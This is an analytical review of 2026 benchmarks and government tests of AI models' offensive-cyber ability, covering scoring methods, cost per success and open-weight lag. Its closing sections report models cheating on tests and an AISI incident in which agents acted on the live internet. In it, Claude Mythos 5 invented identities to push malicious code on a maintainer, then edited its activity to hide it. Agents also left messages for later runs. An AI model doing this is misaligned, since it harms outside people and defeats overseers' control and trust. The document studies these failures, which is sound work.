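Liu and colleagues excluded 12 runs from Opus 4.7's network results because the model stopped for safety reasons. It is unclear how many of these were at Level 0, where models get no hints, because the paper gives the same number for its Level 0 table and its table of all three levels. There should be 24 runs at Level 0 and 72 in total. If all 12 refusals were at Level 0, counting them as failures would lower Opus's average at that level from 15.0% to roughly 7.5%, just above Kimi K2.6. If they were spread evenly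 over the three levels, the average would be about 12.5%, close to Qwen and DeepSeek.

Excluding refused runs makes sense for measuring capability, but it does not replace testing with safeguards off. A model may refuse some kinds of attack more often than others, which would make the remaining runs unrepresentative. Exclusion can also lower the best-of-three score, because the model has fewer than three chances to succeed on any network where it refused a run.

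The two-hour limit probably lowered the scores of slower systems. GLM-5.1's network runs averaged 111 minutes, compared with 85 for GPT-5.5, so many of GLM-5.1's runs must have ended at or near the limit. A longer limit might raise all the scores, since AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in performance on its own ranges as models received more computing power.

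Chance also determines which method a model tries. In one run, GPT-5.5 attacked a server in range 1 with a standard hacking toolkit and failed. In another, it wrote its own exploit for the same server and got in. Three runs are enough to show that the method varies, but too few to estimate how often a model tries each one.

### How open the benchmark is

Because AgentCyberRange is open, outsiders can find mistakes in it. Liu and colleagues write that revealing the vulnerable pages raised success by as much as 21.81 percentage points, but the largest gain in their detailed table is about 16 points on average and 19 for best of three. Readers can see the discrepancy because the paper gives the full results, and they could settle it by rerunning the tests with the tasks and CAGE, which they can't do with AISI's ranges.

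The benchmark is only partly open, however. The project's GitHub page, AgentCyberRange, includes CAGE but only a subset of each track, and links to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, for the rest. The complete network track is there in OpenCyberRange's *PostExploitBench*, but users must request access, and someone reviews each request by hand. Applicants give their affiliation, country and intended use, and must promise not to redistribute the files or use them to train models or improve agents.

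These conditions address both misuse and contamination. The networks reset themselves and score each success automatically, which would help anyone training an attack agent. Manual review may keep out anonymous applicants, but it cannot show what an approved laboratory does with the files. The terms are also confusing because OpenCyberRange lists the dataset under the Apache 2.0 licence, which normally permits redistribution.

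The paper describes the whole route through range 6 and much of the route through range 1, so a future model could learn both from its training data even if its developer never requests access to the locked dataset. Closed ranges are safer from this kind of leak. An open benchmark needs a regular supply of new networks to make up for it. *RangeFactory* (2026) covers tools for building ranges at scale, which could make these networks cheaper.

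Few outsiders seem to have used the benchmark. The network track had five downloads in a month on Hugging Face, and at the end of August 2026 the project's GitHub page listed only the paper's results. Those results probably understate what current models can do, since by September GPT-6 Astra had scored far higher than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench.

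## FrontierCyber: fixed goals on real systems

In June 2026 Irregular announced a benchmark that has no answer key. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes testing models on physical phones, routers, databases and hosted services that run real software, without planting a flaw or telling the model where to look. In contrast, ExploitBench's builders knew every flaw in it, and the Fudan team knew a route through each of its networks. AISI's Zero Energy also has no planted path, but it uses a simulated network, while FrontierCyber uses products in daily use.

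Irregular wanted to combine the strengths of two kinds of evidence. Benchmarks built on known flaws are repeatable, but a model may succeed partly by remembering a published solution. Models also find new flaws in real products, but those discoveries depend on the choice of product, timing and luck, and a new flaw may not allow an attack if the faulty code never runs in ordinary use. Irregular also needed harder tests. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reported that success on the hard tier of Irregular's private, self-contained tasks had risen from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn.

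### What stays fixed

Each challenge has an environment, an objective and a configuration. The environment is the system the model attacks, including its software versions and settings. The objective is what the model must achieve, such as reading a protected file or keeping its access after a restart. The configuration sets the access, tools, passwords and information the model starts with, and its time or token budget.

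Suppose the environment is a phone with a particular set of apps, and the objective is to read a secret string that the testers have stored in a private message. The configuration puts the model on the same wireless network as the phone, with a standard set of tools, no password and a fixed token budget. Models are free to take different approaches, such as looking for a weakness in an app or studying the operating system, but the testers reset the phone before each attempt and check for the same string at the end. If one model's phone had an extra app, the comparison would be unfair, because even a default app can create or remove a route to the string.

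Irregular bases some challenges on older software versions with publicly known flaws, which test whether a model can build an exploit rather than whether it can find a flaw. The defences are also sometimes incomplete. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* highlights a successful attack on a browser's JavaScript engine, but the browser's content sandbox was switched off. A real attacker would usually have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

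### Scoring without a known solution

When the target is an up-to-date phone with no planted flaw, testers do not know how hard the challenge is or whether it has a solution. Irregular therefore predicts whether each challenge will be Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite before any model attempts it. Unlike CVSS, which rates known flaws, Irregular's method has to rate targets whose flaws may be unknown. Irregular considers, among other things, the programming language, how closely others have examined the code, how often they have found flaws in it, how strong the defences are and how many steps an attack would probably take. For a phone or router, it starts with a score for the closest piece of software, such as the browser if the model's only way in is a web page. It then multiplies that score by factors for the way in, the objective and the device's settings.

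Irregular has made similar estimates before. According to its *Introducing SOLVE+*, leading AI developers had used the company's earlier difficulty score, SOLVE, for 18 months. Irregular also built its private tasks with SOLVE, but its experts designed those tasks and so had far more information for estimating their difficulty.

After a run, Irregular reviews what the model did and compares it with the prediction. To succeed, the model must obtain a hidden value that it can get only by reaching the objective. Human experts interpret the rest, with help from an AI scoring agent that Irregular calibrates against their grades. Lee and Brumley's objection to model judges is less serious here because the agent can't score a failure as a full solution.

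A model that fails can still earn partial credit for finding a promising way in, discovering a real flaw or completing part of an attack. Irregular places markers in the environment to detect such progress. For example, a phone's browser should not be able to learn which apps are installed, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably bypassed the browser's limits. This marker works only if the model writes the name, so a model that reasons tersely could get less credit for the same progress.

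Irregular judges a model's capability across the whole suite, because any single prediction may be wrong and any single success may be luck. If the predictions are reasonably good, their errors should partly cancel out over a couple of hundred challenges. A model's success rate should then fall from each band to the next, and the point where it drops off indicates what the model can do.

### Results for two OpenAI models

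The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra do not follow that pattern well.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did about equally badly on Easy, Medium and Hard. Chance could explain Astra's nine-point gap between Medium and Hard, since a gap of that size would not be unusual with, say, 80 challenges in each band. But the difficulty predictions may also be too high for certain kinds of target, and adding more challenges would not correct that. Irregular says it adjusts its difficulty estimates after the runs, but these results use the predicted bands.

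The improvement from Sol to Astra is more convincing, because both models were tested on the same challenges and the totals don't depend on the bands. Irregular calls it the largest gain on any of its three suites, which is true in relative terms, but the average on CyScenarioBench rose by more percentage points, from 27% to 59%. The 86 solved challenges can include some with known flaws, so the total is not a count of new flaws.

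Neither model solved an Elite challenge, but there were only seven (OpenAI, 2026). The 95% Wilson interval for zero successes in seven runs from 0% to 35%, so Astra might still solve a fair share of similar challenges. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra built a working exploit chain for the official release of a hardened browser. It had the source code, web access, up to 64 helper agents and about 41 hours. Irregular's conclusion may therefore hold only for the configurations it used.

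### Snapshots

Irregular ran the two models on the same snapshot, its term for an exact, dated version of the benchmark. A snapshot specifies the challenges, software versions, configurations, checks and scoring rules.

Irregular warns against comparing one model's run in June with another's in September, even if both use the same snapshot. Over the summer, someone may have published a flaw in the software or a new technique for exploiting it, which would make the September model's task easier. If the testers had installed the latest updates before the September run, the task might be harder, because the updates may have fixed a flaw that was exploitable in June.

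A challenge's difficulty can change within an hour. One challenge in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* required running code outside a sandboxed program. The program's developers had added a bug fix to their source code 55 minutes before the test began, but the installed version did not include it. Sol found the fix, treated it as a possible security fix, and completed the challenge five hours after the fix appeared. A model that started an hour earlier would not have had that clue.

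Irregular has published two sets of results for Sol, one when it first assessed the model and one from the comparison with Astra.

| Suite | First results | Comparison with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | 19 of 197 (10%) | 34 of 226 (15%) |
| CyScenarioBench, average | 28% | 27% |
| Short tasks: network attacks | 98% | 94% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 91% | 85% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 56% | 51% |

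Sol's FrontierCyber success rate rose by more than half, while its scores on the other suites fell slightly. A generally better scaffold therefore probably doesn't explain the rise, although Irregular may have improved the one it used for FrontierCyber. Easier new challenges, newly published information and chance could each have contributed. Astra's success rate was two and a half times Sol's on the same snapshot. Comparing it with Sol's first result would overstate the increase as roughly fourfold.

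Testing both models together has its own drawbacks. Irregular has to rerun an older model for each comparison, which it can do only while the developer keeps that model available. The newer model's training data may also include reports of flaws that became public after the older model's training ended.

### Disclosing live flaws

FrontierCyber can find flaws in products in use. One flaw that Sol found let a malicious phone app read, change or delete other apps' files, even on phones with the latest security updates. Another let someone with a read-only database account run commands on the server. Irregular estimates that an experienced practitioner would need several days to find and exploit the database flaw. GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe of the flaws that Sol found, so they are not evidence that Sol had reached a new level of capability.

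Irregular reports such flaws privately to the vendors so that they can repair the product before the details become public, a practice known as responsible disclosure. It said it had disclosed all of Sol's findings and was still disclosing Astra's. Its articles omit product names and technical details because the flaws may remain in systems that people use. That is sensible, but it means outsiders must rely on Irregular's word that a flaw was new and serious.

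Disclosure also means that a challenge that depends on the flaw no longer tests whether a model can discover it. Users may stay exposed for longer, because a fix can reveal the flaw, as in Jaeho Lee's Firefox experiment.

### What outsiders can check

In its announcement, Irregular gave no scores and reported only that models had solved some challenges, made progress on others and found new flaws. It promised a fuller report on the challenges, scoring, results and disclosure, which does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The two articles on OpenAI's models included scores, but no partial-credit results or revised difficulty estimates. Outsiders therefore can't yet assess the most unusual parts of the scoring method.

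Irregular also has commercial ties to the companies whose models it tests. In *A Frontier Fortnight*, Irregular calls itself a "trusted partner" around launches by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, also links it to Meta. Martin reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real systems during tests involving Irregular, which declined to say whether the same problem had affected other clients.

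Irregular needs developers' cooperation, so it has a reason not to offend them. It also develops defences, so it may benefit when people take AI attacks seriously. These interests could bias its scores in opposite directions, but neither shows that the scores are wrong. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. That verdict was unflattering, but OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion itself.

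Irregular could say more about the terms of its work with OpenAI. METR (2026) states at the start of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. In its articles on Sol and Astra, Irregular thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing but does not state who paid for the work or whether OpenAI could change the text.

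### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

On 2 September 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen (2026) launched another commercial measure, the Cyber Weapon Index. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) covers 18 American and Chinese models. The index averages two scores. One measures how well a model finds planted and previously unknown flaws without seeing the programs' source code. The other measures how far it gets through seven stages of an intrusion into a company network. Booz Allen bases the scores on records from the test environment rather than the models' own reports.

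Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 74 for finding flaws and 86 for the intrusion, which gave it an index of 80. A model with scores of 60 and 100 would have the same index but pose a different kind of threat. Booz Allen counts Mythos as the only model to complete the full chain, but also reports that four models gained full control of the network. Booz Allen tested models both with and without login details, which may explain the difference.

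The ranking covers models working without an attack harness, Booz Allen's term for a scaffold that connects a model to hacking tools. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the 15th-place model matched the leader once the firm gave it a harness. A Chinese trade report, CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026), identifies that model as Claude Sonnet, which had scored 13 without the harness.

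Booz Allen itself argues that risk increasingly comes from the whole system of model, harness and tools. If so, the ranking poorly predicts what an attacker could do, because a harness can make up for the gap between 15th place and first. For its first FrontierCyber results, Irregular reported each model's success rate with its strongest scaffold. This is closer to what a capable attacker could achieve, but it does not show how much the scaffold contributed.

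Booz Allen also has a business interest in the subject. It launched the index alongside Vellox Labs Guile, a product for defending against AI attackers, and in its report it urges the United States to speed up that kind of defence. According to CBINEWS, the firm also predicted that most of the other 17 models would match Mythos within six months, or by about March 2027. Booz Allen intends to keep testing models, so its online leaderboard, last updated on 28 October, should eventually show whether the prediction was right.

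## Hardened ranges and comparisons across providers

After Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. Three were in use by December: Doing Life, Doing Life Advanced and Zero Energy. They have stronger defences than The Last Ones. AISI has run models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI on Zero Energy, the hardest of the three.

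### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Designing, building and securing it took five months. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network follows many standard defensive practices. The builders also used threat modelling, working out in advance who might attack a system and how.

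The range has no planted path. It is meant to test whether a model can discover and exploit a route on its own, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Testers could not be sure that a route existed until a model got through, which OpenAI's Astra models did the first time AISI used the range.

| Model | Runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
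| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | no figure | no figure |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, so excluding that run is reasonable. Astra's eleven successes in the other eleven runs give a 95% Wilson interval of 74–100%, or 65–99% if the interrupted run counts as a failure. The other model's twelve successes in twelve runs give 76–100%. Both models would therefore probably succeed in most further attempts under the same conditions.

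The result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, is less certain. AISI notes that Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The contrast with the Astra models is still large, but AISI can't say how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the result can't be converted into a time horizon or a rate of progress.

Both Astra models treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. AISI considers this evidence for OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the top level of risk in the company's safety framework. Under the framework, a model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.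 It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Zero Energy is mainly evidence for the second. It is a single simulated network, so it provides little evidence about "many" critical systems. Whether it counts as a hardened target depends partly on how much importance one gives to the people who would normally be monitoring it.

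The relevant comparison for GPT-6.2 Astra's time on the test is how long human attackers would need. Some news coverage instead compared its fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes, with AISI's five months of work, which Thesis9 points out went into building the test. The fastest run also took about a third of the median time, so it is a poor guide to how long the model usually takes.

### What cost per success adds

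Both Astra models solved the range in every run that finished, so their success rates don't distinguish them. However, the older model took 2.8 times as long and cost 2.6 times as much. Median cost divided by median time is roughly $10 to $11 an hour for both, so GPT-6.2 Astra seems to be cheaper mainly because it finishes sooner.

Cost per success also matters when success rates differ, because it includes the cost of failures. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the average bill is:

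cost per success = cost of a successful run + cost of a failed run × (1 − p)/p

If p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, (1 − p)/p is the average number of failures before a success. It is zero for a model that always succeeds and about 2.3 for one that succeeds 30% of the time, so failures could account for most of the second model's cost. A cheap model with a low success rate can still be economical for an attacker, provided that failed attempts have no other consequences.

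AISI's cost figures for Zero Energy are medians. The Astra models had no completed failures that would add to the cost, but an attacker planning many intrusions would need the mean, which a few very long runs could push well above the median. The figures also exclude the cost of choosing a target and obtaining a model without safeguards.

Prices complicate comparisons over time because a developer can make its model look more efficient by charging less. When Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on its own tests, it assumed the same price per token for both, so the difference in cost reflected only how much text each model needed. Astra's successful runs were still substantially cheaper. Costs at actual prices are also useful, because an attacker would care more about those.

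KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* argues that a median cost of $168 is unlikely to stop a motivated attacker. The success rate alone could not support this claim, since a model that always succeeded at a cost of a million dollars would threaten far fewer organisations.

### Safeguards, defenders and an accidental foothold

Between 10 and 13 November, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI launched the model later that month with tighter safeguards on higher-risk security work. Only approved users can access a more permissive version, and OpenAI monitors them. The result is therefore most relevant to people who can avoid the safeguards, for example by stealing the model.

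The lack of active defenders limits the conclusion more. Zero Energy has automated security controls, but no team watches the network or responds to alarms. AISI says the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm on a live network. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give a security team time to act if it noticed the intrusion. AI defenders sharply reduced attackers' success in experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, so adding defenders to Zero Energy could also greatly lower the perfect score there.

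AISI also misconfigured the range, giving the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The test is therefore weak evidence that the models can break into such a network from outside, and descriptions of them "breaking in" overstate the result.

The mistake does less to weaken the claim that the models can take over the network from within, because The Last Ones also gives models initial access, though deliberately. That access was apparently not enough by itself, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting outside the network and starting inside it separately, which should show how much the extra access helped.

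Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. That gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search, so it is unclear whether a more realistic network would be harder. The models had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes may be able to do more than the range requires. That is true of the models' ability, but their success rate against a monitored company could be lower than on Zero Energy.

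The NCSC's interpretation accounts for most of these limits. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, as quoted by KBY Technologies, warns against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. The NCSC considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's basic security standards, but expects that defenders could detect such attacks. The prediction about weaker networks is reasonable because the Astra models succeeded against better protection than many organisations have.

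All three models in AISI's first Zero Energy results came from OpenAI. A perfect score by one company's models shows that the range can be solved, but not whether the ability is common among frontier models. A week later, AISI published results for two other companies' models, neither of which solved the range. By then, AISI had also compared American and Chinese models on The Last Ones in a joint test with the US government.

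### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI published the joint assessment with AISI on 23 July, so governments had some evidence about the model before anyone could download it. CAISI had tested an earlier Moonshot model in November 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, that model was the most capable Chinese model at the time but lagged behind the leading American models.

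Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. The two institutes also ran ExploitBench, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results.

| Model | Average score | Flaws on which the model ran its own code |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US models | 76.2% | 20 of 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 of 41 |

If the score is the average share of flags, as on the public leaderboard, Kimi K3 earned about five of the 16 flags per flaw. A model could earn five by triggering each flaw and getting no further. Kimi K3's results were probably more mixed, but the average suggests that it seldom gained much control over the program. Its average is more than 40% of the American figure, but the gap is wider at the top tier, where Kimi K3 never succeeded.

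ExploitBench gives firmer evidence than The Last Ones of a gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3's interval overlaps with theirs. On the top tier of ExploitBench, the intervals are 0–9% for Kimi K3 and 34–64% for the American models. These intervals assume that the 41 flaws are independent, which is generous because all are in the same program, but chance is still unlikely to explain a difference of 20 flaws to zero.

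The institutes disabled the American models' system-level safeguards, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits or attacks, so the comparison of capability is fair. It does not show which model would help an ordinary user more, because a criminal could get more use from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses.

CAISI also tracks American and Chinese models on an Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. On a standard Elo scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. The Decoder describes this as a tenfold increase in probability, but a model with a 10% chance of success (odds of one to nine) would rise to a 53% chance (odds of ten to nine). Both countries' models have improved on this scale since early 2025, with the Chinese models consistently behind.

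The Decoder suggests that distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) may explain the gap. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so Fable's answers would include few good examples of such work. A model trained on them could match Fable on general tasks but fall behind on security.

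The joint results fit this explanation but hardly test it, because Moonshot may instead have spent less effort on training its model to write exploits. Chinese models also do not always lag further behind the frontier on cyber tasks than they do overall. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 resembled a model from December 2025 in overall ability but one from February 2026 on cyber tasks.

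### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

Moonshot's next model compared much better with an American rival. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two on the three newer ranges. Anthropic's model dates from June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro that October and its weights in November.

Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, describes Doing Life, a range that simulates a small company following baseline security guidance. Every machine runs antivirus software, and the builders disabled weaker login methods. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 used the same scaffold and standard set of security tools, without internet access. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and Kimi through Moonshot's own service, as a customer would use it, and Kimi refused none of the tasks.

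| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Completed once | Came close, but did not complete it |
| Zero Energy | Not completed | Not completed |

"Comparable" is a fair description of these results, but ten attempts cannot establish that the models are equally good. The intervals for the success rate on Doing Life are 11–60% for Kimi and 6–51% for Mythos 5, so either model could be twice as reliable as the other. The single success on the advanced range adds little evidence, especially since Mythos 5 nearly finished it too.

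*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each of Kimi's successful attacks cost about $42 to run, and that AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. If $42 covers only the successful run and failed runs cost about the same, three successes in ten would put the cost per success on Doing Life at about $140, or between roughly $70 and $390 given the uncertainty in the success rate. If AISI already included the failed runs, $42 is the full cost per success. Because the difference is so large, testers need to state which runs they counted.

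Cost per success can compare models only on the same target, and it has no finite value for a model that never succeeds. The $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra is for a harder network that Kimi did not solve, so these figures also don't show that Kimi attacks more cheaply than Astra.

The Zero Energy results make the Astra models' achievement look less typical of the frontier, but they don't show that OpenAI leads every competitor. Mythos 5 was five months older than GPT-6.2 Astra, and AISI notes that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model. A fair comparison of the companies would use models available at the same time. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger budget or better prompts might also have changed the result.

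Because the ranges had no active defenders, AISI cautions that success on Doing Life or its advanced version does not necessarily mean that a model could compromise a well-defended network.

### How AISI estimates the open-weight lag

AISI measures how many months open-weight models lag behind closed models. It tests an open-weight model, finds the leading closed model with the most similar performance, and counts the time between their release dates. In July 2026, AISI used the following comparisons to estimate a lag of four to seven months.

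| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short, self-contained tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short, self-contained tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The same closed models were the closest matches when AISI used all 96 tasks and raised the cap to 50 million tokens, so the lower cap does not seem to have produced the result. CAISI, using its own tests, also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6. The two government bodies therefore found the same four-month lag on short tasks.

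On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a frontier model, so V4-Pro must have lagged the frontier by more than seven months. The headline estimate is for the best open-weight model on each kind of test, and the typical open-weight model is further behind.

The same method gives a similar lag for Kimi K3. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, close to Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps. Opus 4.6 came out in February and Kimi K3 in July, a lag of about five months. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months on cyber tasks. In December 2025, AISI cited outside data that put the lag for AI capabilities in general at four to eight months.

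The choice of dates affects the estimate. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out four months after Mythos 5, and its weights became available five months after Mythos 5. The later date usually matters more for misuse, because users can then remove any safeguards and the developer can no longer withdraw the model. But Kimi had refused nothing even on Moonshot's own service, so the earlier date may be better here.

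The lag also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. If Mythos Preview, from April, could do as well on Doing Life as Mythos 5, the lag would be at least six months. However, AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it did not tune the scaffold or prompts for them. With more effort, a current open model might match a newer closed one, which would shorten the lag.

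If progress at the frontier accelerates, the gap in ability between the leading models and those behind them grows even when the lag in months stays the same. AISI estimated in February that the time horizon of closed models doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the leaders can manage tasks a little more than half as long as they can, and a model seven months behind can manage tasks about a third as long.

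Open-weight models can also be much cheaper on the tasks they can do. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so failures did not affect the figures. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices and don't cover harder tasks, on which the cheaper model might fail repeatedly.

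In July, AISI warned that its estimate could not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. At least one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, appears to have come close, and AISI now says the gap has "broadly held". If the gap remains four to seven months, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra, which launched in November and solved Zero Energy, between March and June 2027. The NCSC also expects open models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

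## When models cheat or leave the test

A success on a cyber test is evidence of skill only if the model followed the rules. In 2026, testers found that models often looked for ways around the rules, and that some attacked real companies and people while trying to solve an exercise.

### Prohibited shortcuts

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as pursuing a goal through a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. Cyber tests need a careful definition because the testers have asked the model to hack the target machine, but not the software that runs the test. The word "cheating" here does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

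AISI had another language model read the full record of each run and flag cheating. All five models analyzed, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats its rates as minimums because the monitoring model can miss cases.

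Common shortcuts included searching the internet for a solution, attacking a machine that was not the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability. Five models are too few to rule out a trend. Even if more capable models cheat no more often, they might cheat more successfully or be harder to catch.

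In one case, AISI accidentally set up an impossible task. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have worked against less secure infrastructure.

### What cheating does to a score

A flag obtained by cheating counts as a success unless someone detects the cheating. Suppose a model gets the flag without cheating in 40 of 100 runs and through a shortcut in ten more. If no one notices the shortcuts, its reported success rate would be 50% instead of 40%.

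Cheating can inflate best-of-several scores more than averages, because one successful shortcut is enough to mark a task as solved. If every attempt had an independent 14.1% chance of including a shortcut, about 53% of tasks would have at least one in five attempts. The real share is probably lower, since models seem more likely to cheat on tasks they find very hard. But those tasks best distinguish the strongest models from one another. A few false successes on them could also greatly raise a model's time horizon, because AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more.

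AISI's staff review transcripts for all the capability results it publishes. To the best of their knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results, but they can rule out only cheating that they would recognise. AISI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as one that cheating significantly affected. Testers who find a shortcut have to decide how to score the run. Counting it as a failure removes the false success, but the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Removing the shortcut and rerunning the test would show whether it could, but testers often lack the time before a release.

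Asking the model whether it cheated does not replace this work. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to attempts to cheat and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules, since they often acknowledged the action but called it acceptable.

Reviewers can't rely on a model's written reasoning either, so they have to examine what the model did. Models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the step in question. Other times, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Better automatic checks help. ExploitBench's oracles, for example, give no credit for a copied answer. But checking the result cannot detect every forbidden way of reaching it.

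### The incident at AISI

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an AI agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped the evaluation within about an hour, and AISI disclosed the incident the following week.

The evaluation compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in ten of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

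The most serious incident was an attempted supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. Mythos 5 invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

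| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0–8% |

These Wilson intervals are too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. This carryover between runs also undermines the range's ordinary scores, since a success rate over several runs is meaningful only if every run starts from the same conditions.

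AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and they did not break out of its test environment. AISI had also turned off the developers' misuse filters and had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people). In some runs, a faulty prompt misled the agent into treating the range as solvable only by going beyond the intended scope. That cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also went beyond that scope in some runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

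### Anthropic's four incidents

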